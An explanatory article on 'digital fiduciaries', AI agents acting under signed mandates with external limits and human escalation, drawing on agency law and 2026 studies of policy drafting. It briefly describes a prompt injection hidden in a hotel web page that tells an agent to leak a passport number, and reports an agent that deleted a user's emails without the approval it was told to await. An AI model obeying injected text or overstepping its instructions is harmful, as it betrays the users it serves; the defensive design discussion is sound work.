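# Digital fiduciaries: AI agents with written mandates, enforced limits and escalation to humans

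## What a digital fiduciary is

A digital fiduciary is an AI agent that acts continuously on someone's behalf under a written mandate. Separate software enforces limits on what the agent can do, and the agent refers certain decisions to a human before acting. For example, a small firm might have one book staff travel for six months. The agent buys cheap fares on its own but asks the office manager to approve expensive ones. If it tries to spend more than the monthly budget, another program blocks the payment. The name comes from fiduciary law, which is several centuries old, and much of the dispute about digital fiduciaries concerns how far that law can apply to software.

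A fiduciary is a person or institution that holds power over someone else's affairs and must use it for that person's benefit. Doctors, lawyers, investment managers and the guardians of children are familiar examples. Clients usually hand over money, secrets or decisions because they lack the expertise to manage alone, which also makes it hard for them to judge the service they get. Sitkoff (2013), in *The Fiduciary Obligations of Financial Advisors*, argued that the problem arises because the adviser needs discretion to use powers that the client cannot observe. Payment by results does not solve it, because an adviser whose fee rises with returns has a reason to take more risk than the client wants. The law mainly responds by requiring fiduciaries to act loyally and competently, and holding them liable if they fail to.

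### The duties of a human agent

Agency is the fiduciary relationship closest to the one between a person and an AI agent. The standard American text on agency is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006). It is not legislation, but courts and lawmakers widely treat it as authoritative. Agency arises when one person, the principal, and another, the agent, agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control. Here, "legal agent" means the legal role and "agent" alone means the software.

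*AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues, 2026) sets out the duties that a legal agent owes under the Restatement. Five of these duties recur in arguments about AI.

| Duty | What the legal agent must do | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty (§§8.01–8.04) | Act for the principal's benefit, take no secret benefit from others, and neither represent the other side nor compete | A property broker steers a buyer toward the house that pays the broker a higher commission |
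| Care (§8.08) | Show the diligence and competence expected of a legal agent in similar circumstances | An accountant misses a filing deadline that any competent accountant would have met |
| Obedience (§8.09) | Stay within the principal's authorisation and follow lawful instructions | A bidder at an auction goes to £12,000 after the client set a ceiling of £10,000 |
| Disclosure (§8.11) | Tell the principal the facts that matter to the job | A broker learns that the roof leaks and keeps quiet |
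| Confidentiality (§8.05) | Keep the principal's information from serving anyone else's purposes | A lawyer trades shares on what a client told her |

Some of these duties are much easier for a machine to check than others. Obedience suits automatic limits because a program can compare a bid with a ceiling. A ceiling can't determine whether the broker showed the right house, which depends on the houses she passed over and her reasons. The principal can consent to a conflict of interest, but only after the legal agent has disclosed the material facts and dealt fairly. The consent must cover a specific act, or a specified type of act that belongs to the ordinary course of the work, so a blanket advance waiver would not qualify.

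### What the software does

An AI agent takes a goal, breaks it into steps and carries them out, usually using a language model connected to tools and a memory. A chatbot, by contrast, returns text and waits for the next question. *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), gives the example of travel, where a chatbot drafts an itinerary, while an agent compares prices across booking sites and pays with stored card details.

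The model produces only text. To change anything in the world, it writes a tool call, a short structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. A call to "book flight", for example, might include a route, a date, a passenger and a price. Ordinary software reads the request, runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which selects the next step. If the agent has no other way to act on the outside world, every purchase, email and deletion passes through a point where another program can inspect it and refuse it.

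That point matters because a language model cannot reliably separate its principal's instructions from other text. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. For example, a hotel's web page might include an instruction, in white text on a white background, to send the guest's passport number to an outside address. Cheong and colleagues observe that people who deal with a human agent can bribe or persuade her but cannot directly interfere with her reasoning. A prompt injection lets an attacker do roughly that to an AI agent.

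An agent can go wrong without an attacker. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe a security researcher at Meta who reported in February 2026 that her agent had deleted emails without her approval, although she had told it to recommend deletions and wait. Her instruction was not an enforced limit, so the agent was still able to delete emails.

### Three meanings of the term

Richard Whitt, a former policy director at Google, uses "digital fiduciary" to mean an institution. In *Hacking the SEAMs* (2021), he proposed that companies, credit unions, public libraries or a new profession should voluntarily accept duties of care and loyalty toward clients and manage their online dealings. The duties would increase with the level of service. A "data guardian" that tightens privacy settings and patches software owes a duty of care. An "information mediator" that filters what reaches the client must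 also be free of conflicts of interest, and a "digital advocate" must actively promote the client's best interests. In this scheme, a personal AI is a tool that the advocate supplies.

*Rise of the Knowmebots* (Whitt, 2025) shifts the focus to the AI agent and distinguishes its capability from its relationship with the person it represents. A very capable agent may still be what the security writer Bruce Schneier calls a double agent, one that appears to work for the user but secretly works for someone else. Whitt again proposes voluntary intermediaries as the remedy, though he concedes that few exist, and Schneier doubts that markets alone will produce them.

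The term can also refer to the software itself. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) argues that designers should build conversational assistants to a fiduciary standard, because a system that seems human and presents itself as an adviser invites the trust people place in advisers. If payday lenders had funded the platform, for example, such an assistant would have to disclose this to a user who asked about small-business loans. Erickson grants that the duty may in practice have to rest on the companies that design and deploy the assistant.

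Genasci Smith and colleagues use "agent fiduciary" as shorthand for a duty of loyalty that developers and deployers would bear, since software has no legal personhood and no assets to pay a judgment.

Here the term refers to software, as in Erickson's use, but to software that acts as well as converses and is subject to external limits and human approvals. The definition matters because evidence about one meaning of the term proves little about the others. A travel-booking agent could stay within its mandate and still choose the permitted hotel that pays its provider a commission, so the software would pass its checks even though the company behind it had been disloyal. A company under a strict legal duty may also run an agent that follows instructions hidden in a web page. Whitt's kind of institution could have either fault.

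### From platforms to agents

Efforts to apply fiduciary law to digital services began with personal data, about a decade before AI agents were in common use. Jack Balkin of Yale Law School introduced the "information fiduciary" in a 2014 essay. Balkin (2015) compared online services with doctors and lawyers because the services keep their operations secret and encourage trust, while users can neither understand nor monitor what will happen to their information. He concluded that the services should owe users duties over that information, though perhaps narrower ones than a doctor owes. He also argued that if these duties were fiduciary, governments could enforce them through privacy rules without violating the First Amendment's protection of speech.

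Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, thought the comparison misleading and feared it would make people complacent about the platforms' power. In *Symposium*, a short introduction to the essay, they gave their reasons, using Facebook as the test case. Directors of a listed company already owe duties to its shareholders, and what is good for Facebook's users will often be bad for shareholders as long as only advertisers pay. A doctor needs a patient's history to treat the patient, whereas a communications network can run without most of the data Facebook collects. A lawyer's clients also understand the core terms of the relationship, while surveys suggested that over two-thirds of Facebook's users did not know the company gathered data to classify their interests.

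Defenders addressed the point about shareholders. *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020) identifies the supposed conflict with Delaware corporate law as a main ground of opposition. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that in healthcare and finance, duties to patients and clients coexist with duties to shareholders and sometimes override them, which gives the defence some support.

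The more stubborn difficulty was that platforms, as Cheong and colleagues put it, serve many users whose interests conflict and rarely receive a task from any of them. A network that ranks posts for a billion people cannot favour each one. An AI agent does receive a task. In their example, a user asks her agent to book a flight home that lands before her daughter's recital and to move her dentist appointment if it clashes with the flight, much as she would ask a human assistant. Marks similarly argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (2026) that Balkin's proposal never took hold in law because platforms lacked a defined purpose, meaningful delegation and the vulnerability that comes with trust, and that companies now market AI systems as advisers, therapists and agents in ways that cultivate all three.

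When a user delegates tasks to an agent, the complaint that the service does nothing individual for her no longer applies, and the agent really needs her calendar and card number. Delegation does not solve the shareholder problem that Khan and Pozen identified, since an agent's provider may still earn more from a referral fee than from a good booking. Cheong and colleagues are more pessimistic and argue that current AI agents cannot fulfil the fiduciary duties at all.

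### Errands and standing authority

A principal who asks an agent to book her a seat to Lisbon on 3 May knows the facts when she gives the instruction and sees the result the same day, and the errand ends when the ticket arrives. She loses most of that protection if she asks the agent to keep her booked for every board meeting this year. The agent will then act at times she did not choose and on facts she did not foresee, and its authority will last until something ends it.

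OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread rapidly in early 2026, works in this continuous way. A timer wakes it at intervals to check its objectives and act, often while the user sleeps. In Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* (2026), Winston Ma, who teaches at New York University's law school, compared it with a trustee, who has continuous authority and must use discretion without a new instruction for each act. But Ma noted that the agent has no legal personhood and holds no title to assets, and that its "fiduciary duty" is only a system prompt, a standing set of instructions to the model that courts cannot currently enforce.

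A digital fiduciary also differs from a trustee in a way that benefits the principal. A trustee normally holds the property and decides in the beneficiary's place. A legal agent stays under the principal's control. Under the American Law Institute's text, the principal can revoke the agent's authority even if they agreed otherwise, with narrow exceptions. A digital fiduciary has a trustee's continuity, but if its builders do their work, the principal can revoke its authority as they could a legal agent's.

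Long-running authority is also more likely than an errand to be affected by the rules on when authority ends. Under the Restatement, it ends when circumstances change so much that the legal agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree, or when the legal agent has notice that the principal has died. A human assistant would hear that the board had cancelled its meetings or that her employer had died, but software on a timer keeps booking flights unless someone has arranged for that news to reach it. This is a good reason to give every mandate an expiry date.

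### The working loop

In the travel example, the loop begins when the office manager writes the mandate. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper on delegation to AI, sets three minimum conditions for such a record. The principal must create it by her own act of authorisation, the agent's conduct on her behalf must originate in it, and she must be able to revoke it. The manager lets the agent book economy seats until 30 June. It may book seats costing up to £400 without asking her, but it needs her approval for more expensive ones, may not book upgrades, and must keep the month's total within £5,000. *Mandato* (2026), a technical design for digitally signed mandates, includes the same elements. Each grant in it names a tool, constrains the tool's arguments, is labelled "auto", "confirm" or "forbid", and may include a quota, a limit on a total or a rate.

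Then an airline cancels a flight. The agent monitoring the booking proposes a tool call to buy a replacement seat for £320. The call goes first to the enforcement point, a component outside the agent that compares the tool, the price and the month's running total with the grant. This check doesn't consider the agent's reasons, so a prompt injection that changes what the agent proposes cannot raise the spending limit.

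The £320 seat goes through. A £610 seat would wait for the manager to review it, and an upgrade would fail, but the log would record the attempt. The quota can also stop a purchase that looks harmless by itself. Fifteen seats at £320 come to £4,800, and a sixteenth would break the monthly limit. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which the agent acts alone within the limits of its delegation, asks in borderline cases, and outside those limits either abstains or escalates by handing the decision to a human. On this view, humans don't need to approve every action, because institutions already delegate by approving rules.

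The system records each outcome with the proposed call, the grant that applied and the name of anyone who approved the call. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a design for agents' credentials, uses one flag to show that the agent was acting within its mandate and another to show that a human approved the specific action. Anyone investigating a bad booking will want to know whether the rule was too loose or a person approved the booking carelessly.

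At the end of the month, the manager or an auditor reads the record. Every fare may have been within the limits but come from an airline that was never the cheapest, a pattern that no check on a single call would reveal. The manager can tighten the grants, renew the mandate when it expires, let it lapse or revoke it early. A human agent loses authority only on receiving notice of the revocation, but a digital agent's next call fails once the manager revokes the mandate at the enforcement point, whether or not the agent has been notified. The manager also has to tell the airline, because in the law of human agency an outsider who reasonably believes that the authority continues may still hold the principal to a transaction.

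## Writing the mandate

A principal has to understand a mandate well enough to sign it, and a program has to apply it without interpreting it. These demands conflict because people state permissions in sentences, while programs compare values in fields. *Mandato* (August 2026) starts from the program's requirements and defines the mandate as a digitally signed record. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (September 2026) starts from the act of delegation and accepts much simpler records. Many principals will instead type what they want and leave a language model to draft the rules.

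### The fields

The *Mandato* record has eight fields, M = (id, P, A, Σ, Γ, V, D, σ). The table shows their values for an invented case where a householder lets an agent pay her bills for 90 days.

| Field | What it records | Household-bills agent (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| id | A unique identifier | HB-0127 |
| P, principal | The person, organisation or role giving the authority, tied to a verifiable identity | The householder, identified by a digital certificate |
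| A, agent | The software receiving the authority, identified by a cryptographic key, its deployment, and its model and version | The bills agent running on her account |
| Σ, scope | A set of grants | Two grants, set out below |
| Γ, conditions | Circumstances of the call, such as time of day, the session it comes from and a declared purpose | Sessions opened from her account; purpose "household bills" |
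| V, validity | When the authority starts and ends | 1 December 2026 to 28 February 2027 |
| D, delegation policy | Whether the agent may pass authority to other agents, and how far | Not allowed |
| σ, signature | The principal's digital signature over all the other fields | Hers |

Because the signature covers every other field, raising a limit afterwards would invalidate it. The agent field includes the model version, so on a strict reading, if the provider upgraded the model, the agent would have no authority until the householder signed again. The system copies the purpose into every log record, which helps an auditor, but stating a purpose does not prove that a payment serves it.

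In the paper, each grant has the form g = (τ, Π, κ, q), where τ is the tool, Π the parameter constraints, κ the oversight class and q an optional quota. The householder's two grants follow.

| Tool | Parameter constraints | Oversight class | Quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay bill | The payee's account is one of four on her list (electricity, water, internet, insurance); the amount is at most €300 | auto | €1,500 per calendar month |
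| Change supplier | The service is electricity, internet or insurance | confirm | None |

The list contains account numbers, not company names, so a forged invoice with the electricity company's name and a stranger's account number would fail the test. The system matches tool names against the tools on offer when the mandate takes effect. If the bank later adds a "pay bill instantly" tool, the agent does not get access to it.

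*Mandato* describes a system still under construction and reports no results yet. Its author plans to measure, among other things, how much delay checking adds to each call and what share of real authorisation needs fits the format.

### Three calls and three outcomes

When the agent proposes a call, the enforcement point looks for a grant that admits it. A grant admits the call if the signature is valid, the call falls within the mandate's dates and conditions, the tool matches, every parameter passes its test and the quota has room. The decision rule is then short:

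- Permit the call if a grant that admits it has the class "auto".
- Escalate it to a human if a grant that admits it has the class "confirm".
- Deny it in every other case.

No language model takes part in deciding whether a payment goes through. Suppose the agent has already spent €410 in December when, on the 9th, it proposes to pay the electricity company €142. The payment goes through because the account is on the list, the amount is below €300 and the new monthly total would be €552.

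A week later, the agent finds a cheaper electricity tariff and proposes to switch. The second grant permits the call, but its class is "confirm", so the call waits for the householder to confirm it. She sees the proposed switch next to the clause of the mandate that requires her confirmation.

In January the insurer sends a renewal bill for €340. The account is on the list, but the amount is too high for the first grant and the second covers a different tool, so the rule denies the payment. That may surprise a householder who expected the agent to ask her about larger bills, but a limit on an "auto" grant does not authorise the agent to ask about payments above it. For that, she would need a third grant with the class "confirm", covering payments between €300 and, say, €600.

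Denial by default also affects payments to new suppliers. If the householder approves the switch to a new electricity company, that company's account is still not on her list, so the rule will deny its first bill until she signs an amended mandate.

The third oversight class, "forbid", adds less protection than its name suggests. The rule already denies any call that no grant admits, so a "forbid" grant mainly puts a prohibition on record. Read literally, the rule also permits a call if any "auto" grant admits it, even if a "forbid" grant covers the same call. A householder who wanted to exclude insurance would therefore have to take the insurer off the list of payees rather than add a prohibition. In Cedar, a language for writing access rules, a matching prohibition always defeats a matching permission, as *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) explains. Anyone moving rules between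 systems needs to know which convention applies.

### Why a cap on each payment is not enough

Ten payments of €290 to the electricity company would each pass the €300 test. Together they total €2,900, almost twice what the householder meant to allow in a month. A test that checks each call separately cannot detect this, because the tenth payment is identical to the first.

Such a series can also arise without an attacker. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent failures that involve no attack, describes an agent that loses track of what it has done and sets up a duplicate recurring rent payment. Limits on totals are therefore common in agent designs. A sample specification for a travel agent in *The Missing Layer* (2026) requires confirmation for large charges and caps the session's total. AP2, a protocol for agent payments, already has fields for cumulative budgets and for the number of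 times a payment may recur, according to *ActWithin* (2026).

With the €1,500 quota, five payments of €290 go through, for a total of €1,450. A sixth would bring the total to €1,740. To stop it, the program must add the proposed amount before comparing the total with the quota. If it only tests whether the quota is already used up, the sixth payment passes because €1,450 is below €1,500. *Token Budgets* (2026), a study of agents that overran their spending limits, found this weakness in tools that track money but check it after the call, and so still admit one payment too many. It also found that several popular agent frameworks limit the number of calls, which does not limit the money spent.

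The definition of a month also affects how much the agent can spend. The householder's 90 days cover exactly three calendar months, so the agent can spend at most €4,500. A 90-day mandate starting on 15 December would include parts of four calendar months and allow €6,000. Even with her dates, the agent could spend €1,500 on 31 December and another €1,500 the next day. A limit on spending in any 30 consecutive days would prevent both problems, but it would be harder for her to check against a bank statement.

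A quota limits the damage from a mistake without preventing it. If the householder owed the electricity company €290 once, the agent could still pay it five times. That would leave €50 of the quota for the rest of the month and block a genuine water bill. A limit of one payment per supplier per month would be a better rule against duplicates, but adding a second, stricter grant for each supplier would not enforce it. Any one grant is enough to allow a call, so the original grant would still allow the duplicates. The householder would have to add the limit to the original grant or replace that grant with a stricter one.

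Even so, the payee list and quota together greatly limit the possible damage. *Mandato* assumes that an attacker who takes over the agent can use everything the mandate grants. Such an attacker could spend at most €4,500 of the householder's money, all of it paid to companies she already deals with and can ask for a refund.

### A deliberately small language

A grant can test only whether a parameter is present or absent, equals a value, belongs to a list, falls within a numerical range or, if it is a validated identifier, begins with a given string. *Mandato* keeps the language this small so that every check finishes in constant time and the system can explain each test in one line. A richer language would let the principal write a small program, which someone would then have to audit.

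At the other extreme, AgentSpec, one of the systems in Michael and Roesner's survey *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), lets users write the policy themselves in code. Code can express almost any rule, but few householders could tell whether it was correct.

The small language cannot express many ordinary wishes. "Pay the bill unless it is 20% higher than last month's" compares a call with an earlier one, which a test on a single parameter cannot do. "Pay only if the amount matches the invoice" compares the payment with a document. "Switch only if the new tariff is cheaper over a year" requires a calculation and a forecast. "Tell me if anything looks odd" has no fixed meaning. *Mandato* accepts this limit and states that "constraints bound authority, not judgment". Its plan is to catalogue the needs that the language cannot express and extend the language one version at a time.

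When a system cannot express a condition on a permission, the rule it enforces can be too broad or too narrow. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) exported rules to the Policy Machine, an access-control system from the US standards institute NIST. The export language could not state a condition such as "after registration closes". Their default export kept the permission and turned the condition into a comment, which nothing enforces. A stricter version left out every conditional permission, so the Policy Machine refused those requests even when the condition was met.

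A mandate with oversight classes offers a third option, sending the matter to a human. A price and an account number describe most of what matters about paying a bill, but no range or list could describe a good change of supplier, so the householder's supplier changes carry the class "confirm".

### A thermostat can have a mandate

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* sets a much lower bar for what counts as a mandate. It judges a record by its role, not its format, so a mandate needs no signature, quota or list of tools. Even a thermostat setting counts as a minimal, partial mandate. A person who sets the dial to 20 degrees gives the device a task, the device acts on that record, and the person can change or clear it at any time. The paper classes the thermostat as a delegated system, not an agent, because the device weighs nothing before it responds. A setting that only adjusts a service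 someone else designed, such as how often a shopping app sends offers, would normally fail the test because the behaviour originates with the designer.

Under this definition, the householder creates a mandate by typing "keep the bills paid". An enforcement point could not enforce that sentence, but it states a goal, which the *Mandato* record lacks. Her signed record lists what the agent may do but doesn't require it to do anything. An agent could pay no bills for 90 days, and let the electricity company cut her off, without breaching that record.

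Under the looser definition, a mandate can include goals and the principal's tolerance of risk. The agent must then translate the mandate into what to pursue, what is permitted and what should matter most. In the paper's example, "take care of my travel" becomes a standing intention to monitor and book trips, rules that cap spending and forbid unconfirmed bookings, and a preference for punctuality. Only the rules resemble a set of grants. According to the paper, this translation is one of the first points at which delegation can fail, because any misunderstanding of what the principal meant carries over into everything the agent does later.

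A later instruction does not by itself fix a bad translation, because under the paper's rules an instruction operates within the mandate and cannot widen it. If the householder types "pay the plumber €400", the payment stays outside the agent's authority unless she amends the mandate through the same kind of act that created it. This is inconvenient for her, but it also prevents a message that merely looks like hers from raising the limits.

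### From sentences to rules

People rarely want to fill in lists and ranges. Of the 21 proposed permission systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, six let users write permissions in ordinary language, and another five predict permissions from the user's request or other context, so the user doesn't have to supply rules.

A system can use an ordinary sentence in two ways. It can keep the sentence and have a language model judge each call against it. This preserves wishes such as "tell me if anything looks odd", but every decision then depends on a model that an attacker may be able to mislead. Alternatively, a model can convert the sentence into fixed rules once, before the agent starts. The principal can inspect those rules, and text that the agent reads later cannot change them. But if the model makes a mistake in the conversion, the program will consistently enforce the wrong rule. For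 payments, the second method is safer, provided that someone finds the mistakes before signing.

Even a one-word rule has to be translated into decisions about specific tools. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) built a system in which users apply "allow", "ask" or "never" to plain categories such as spending money or deleting something, and a language model decides which categories each tool belongs to. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each category, the system failed to block 14% of the tools in the forbidden category and wrongly blocked 4% of the tools outside it. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced the 14% only to 11%, because the model had assigned high confidence to most of its mistakes. Yan concluded that the model's categorization was not reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own.

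### How often the drafts are wrong

The strongest recent models nearly always write rules that are valid in form, but the rules often don't match the requirement they were meant to express. *RAISE* (Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) tested models on 375 written requirements, with one attempt at each to produce a policy in Cedar. A correct policy had to allow everything the requirement called for and nothing it ruled out, so a failed one might be too broad, too narrow or both. GPT-6 Astra wrote valid Cedar in 98% of cases, but only 33.6% of its policies were correct. For Claude Opus 5 the figures were 100% and 30.7%.

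In one of their examples, a company lets its finance managers make payments only during business hours. The invoice must also have been approved, unless the request comes from the company's own network. A natural draft writes the network exception as a separate permission. That draft is valid and reads well, but it lets a manager on the company network pay at midnight, because the separate permission does not repeat the restriction on hours. The same mistake is possible in a *Mandato* record, where a single grant that admits a request is enough to allow it.

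These figures probably overstate the risk for a simple mandate. A program generated the requirements by combining roles, thresholds, overrides and time limits, and a household would seldom need so many at once. Both models also passed about 70% of the individual checks, which means many of the failed policies were partly right. Vatsa and colleagues, from the same research group, ran a separate test of 200 cases and found that a model drafting directly from the requirements matched the reference policy 66% of the time.

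Single sentences are easier still. Habib and colleagues had a model fill in a fixed template for each of 714 sentences, recording who may do what, to which resource and under what condition. Ordinary code then built the policy. The researchers judged 95.7% of the results faithful to the original sentences, without knowing which system had produced each rule. But at that rate, a ten-sentence mandate would be free of errors only about 64% of the time, assuming errors were independent.

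A model's accuracy in writing rules also depends on how many things the rules can refer to. In *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (Wessner, 2026), models turned help-desk requests into rules for computer networks. The best reached 96.9% accuracy on small networks, but some fell below 20% as the networks grew. An approach designed for larger networks brought accuracy back up to as much as 98.7%. A mandate for a household with four suppliers should therefore be easier to write correctly than one for a company with thousands of payees.

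Errors that make a rule too broad are more dangerous than those that make it too narrow, because people usually notice a narrow rule when a bill goes unpaid. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) describes how a model can make a rule too broad by dropping a qualifier such as "when assigned", or by turning "the assigned nurse" into "any nurse". Similarly, the householder's instruction to "pay outstanding bills" could become permission to pay any bill, including one she had already settled.

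In their tests, a model with a single prompt left out the ownership condition in three of the five policies that needed one, and the status condition in four of nine. These samples are far too small to estimate a rate. Their headline result of 15.3% correct across 372 statements also needs careful interpretation, because the model returned no policy for 295 of them. Of the 77 policies it wrote, 74% passed every test.

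Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured excess permissions directly. His models read a description of a workplace task and predicted which of 15 permissions it required. Claude Haiku 4.5 granted at least one unnecessary permission on 42% of 100 test tasks and withheld a necessary one on 11%. A much smaller model trained for the job granted unnecessary permissions less often, on 23% of the tasks, but withheld necessary ones more often, on 21%. Neither model met the standard Noyan had set in advance for real use.

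Imperfect limits can still be much better than the usual alternative of giving the agent every permission it might need. The small model, combined with fixed limits for each department, removed 84% of the risk-weighted exposure created by those broad permissions. This figure somewhat overstates the benefit, because it also counts the removal of permissions that the tasks needed.

### Checking a draft before signing

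Structural tests catch few of these errors. Habib and colleagues report that, in an earlier system by the same group, researchers planted errors that made rules too broad, and five structural tests caught only 9.2% of them. Such tests can miss a rule that opens a patient's whole record when the sentence allowed only the patient's medical identifier, because the rule is still well formed.

Translating the rules back into ordinary language works better. In the newer system, a program writes each rule as an English sentence, and a separate call to a language model judges whether the source text states it. Together with a few simple rule checks, this check sent 10.5% of the sentences to a person and found 26 of the 31 that contained errors. The other five would have taken effect unless someone noticed them independently.

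Vatsa and colleagues go further and settle what the requirements mean before any policy exists. Their system, AutoCedar, breaks the requirements into small statements, and a reviewer approves each one. It then calculates what the final policy must allow and what it must not allow, and tests drafts against both limits. When a draft fails, the test can often produce a specific request that the draft wrongly allows or denies. This raised the match with the reference policies from 66% to 89%. The reviewer can be a person or another model, so the result does not show how well a householder would review the statements.

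The review also covers questions that the original text left open. For example, a document may allow band members and the producer to download a track without specifying whether anyone else can. AutoCedar prompts the reviewer to say whether the list is complete, but it cannot detect when the reviewer has approved the wrong vocabulary. If "band member" is defined as a general role instead of membership of that band, members of every band can download the track, and every later check will pass.

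The most useful check on the household mandate may be an example that she did not think of, such as "This mandate would allow five payments of €290 to the electricity company in one month." An example like this is easier to judge than a range and a quota, and a program can generate it from the grants without a language model.

Principals also have to choose an oversight class for each grant, and the evidence suggests that they avoid committing themselves. In the main part of Yan's study, 35 people from outside the software industry each set four rules for a simulated assistant. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. For spending money, 31 of the 35 chose "ask", which in the household example would send even the smallest water bill to the householder for approval. But participants could not set amounts, so they could not allow a €40 bill but hold back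 a €400 one. Some might have delegated more if they could have set a cap.

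## Filling the gaps a mandate leaves

The householder's mandate allows the agent to pay her electricity company up to €300 at a time. One month the company misreads her meter and bills her €270 instead of the usual €90. The mandate permits this payment but has no rule for misread meters, so the agent has to judge whether to pay the bill or query it.

Broader instructions leave far more unspecified. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, considers a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting with $100,000. The user has not said which platforms the agent may use, what it must report or whether it may pass work to other agents.

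### Why contracts have gaps

A complete contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every possible situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain why people almost never write one. The parties cannot foresee everything, and drafting terms for unlikely events can cost more than it is worth. Some terms would depend on facts that neither side could prove in court. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. Even a simple promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 omits what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

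The householder has the same difficulties. She did not think of misread meters, and she would not spend a weekend listing possible billing errors. Good customer service matters to her, but the mandate's simple tests cannot measure it. When the mandate expires after 90 days, she can revise its terms based on how the agent has behaved.

Courts and customs fill many of the gaps in agreements between people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example from earlier AI safety research. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and is rewarded only for moving the boxes. If a vase later appears in its path, the robot knocks it over. A worker paid only to move boxes would walk around the vase, because her contract also has implied terms. If she broke it, she might have to pay for the damage or lose her job, and she would probably feel ashamed.

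Adding a rule about vases would not solve the problem. Nobody would mind a broken vase if the boxes held urgent medical supplies, though perhaps they would if the patients considered the vase sacred. A full list of such norms would be as hard to write as a complete contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that an AI system will need to predict which actions a community would condemn and count that condemnation against those actions.

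They wrote before language models became the usual basis for agents. A current model can explain why a removal worker should avoid a vase, so it already has some of the knowledge they wanted. But it cannot lose its job or pay damages, and its training may reward the wrong thing. They describe a repair shop that paid its mechanics for each repair, which encouraged them to recommend unnecessary ones. Repairs were much easier to count than honest diagnoses. Similarly, an agent trained only to cut bills might choose a supplier that never answers the phone.

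### An open-ended duty

Kolt points out that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield do not discuss the common law of agency. That law deals with gaps by requiring legal agents to use their discretion loyally and carefully. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, Benthall and Shekman (2023) report one justification from legal economists: these duties stand in for the terms the parties would have agreed to if they could have negotiated everything. The parties need not list every case in advance, because a court can review the agent's conduct afterwards.

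But the court then has to decide what the principal's interest was. This is easier for trust investments, because the prudent investor rule requires trustees to follow modern portfolio theory, which weighs returns against risk. A court can compare the trustees' choices with that standard. Courts give company directors more freedom and mostly ask whether they made an informed decision in good faith.

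Neither approach suits the case of the misread meter, because there is no accepted theory of paying household bills and it is unclear what good faith would mean for software. A reviewer could still ask what the agent knew, what else it could have done and what the householder would have wanted. If the householder herself cannot say what she would have wanted, the duty gives the reviewer little help.

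### Context and principals

Benthall and Shekman turn the duty into a six-step procedure for designing or auditing an AI system, covering context, principals, interests, aggregation, loyalty and care. They wrote it for organisations that owe fiduciary duties and use AI in their work. They did not try it on a working system.

They start with context because nobody is a fiduciary for every purpose. A doctor owes a patient duties about treatment but not about his pension. The designer has to identify the setting's purpose, the roles people play in it and the norms they follow. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026), a test of personal agents, gives the example of a home address, which belongs on a delivery form but not in a group email about a friend's birthday dinner. Researchers are still working out how to turn such norms into technical requirements. This is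 harder for a general-purpose assistant, which may handle a medical letter and a dinner invitation within the same minute.

Next, the designer has to decide who the principals are. The person typing may not be one of them. If a daughter sets up an agent to pay her father's bills from his account, the father is the principal. In Benthall and Shekman's example, a medical system serves its patients' best interests but has a separate interface that obeys the staff who operate it. The designer has to choose the principals based on the legal and social setting, since data about users cannot settle the question. This choice can still leave out people the agent affects, such as a lodger who would also lose power if the agent failed to pay the electricity bill.

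### Working out her interests

In the third step, the designer decides how to assess the principal's interests. The evidence could come from the householder's behaviour, her stated preferences or measures of her well-being. If she usually pays her bills a week late, her payment record doesn't show whether she wants to keep her money for as long as possible or simply forgets. People often hire a fiduciary because they have trouble acting in their own interests, which makes their past behaviour a poor guide. Stated preferences change with the wording of the question, and general measures of well-being reveal little about which electricity tariff someone should choose.

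The designer also has to decide how much future benefits count. Benthall and Shekman use a standard formula for the value of taking action *a* in situation *s*:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β E[V(s′)]

Here r is the immediate reward, E[V(s′)] is the expected value of the situation that follows, and β is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A lower β represents a more impatient person.

For example, switching electricity supplier might cost a householder €60 today and save her €8 a month for a year. If β is 0.99 a month, the savings are worth about €90 today, so she should switch. If it is 0.90, they are worth about €52, so she should stay. She has to confirm any switch, but the agent chooses which tariffs to show her, and nobody has told it how patient she is. Benthall and Shekman suggest that a fiduciary system might assume more patience than its principal shows, much as a financial adviser encourages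 a client to save.

### An unknown attitude to risk

A fixed tariff would cost the householder €1,200 over the year. A variable tariff has an even chance of costing €1,000 or €1,300, so on average it is €50 cheaper. The right choice for her depends on how much she minds the chance of paying €100 more, so better price data would not settle it.

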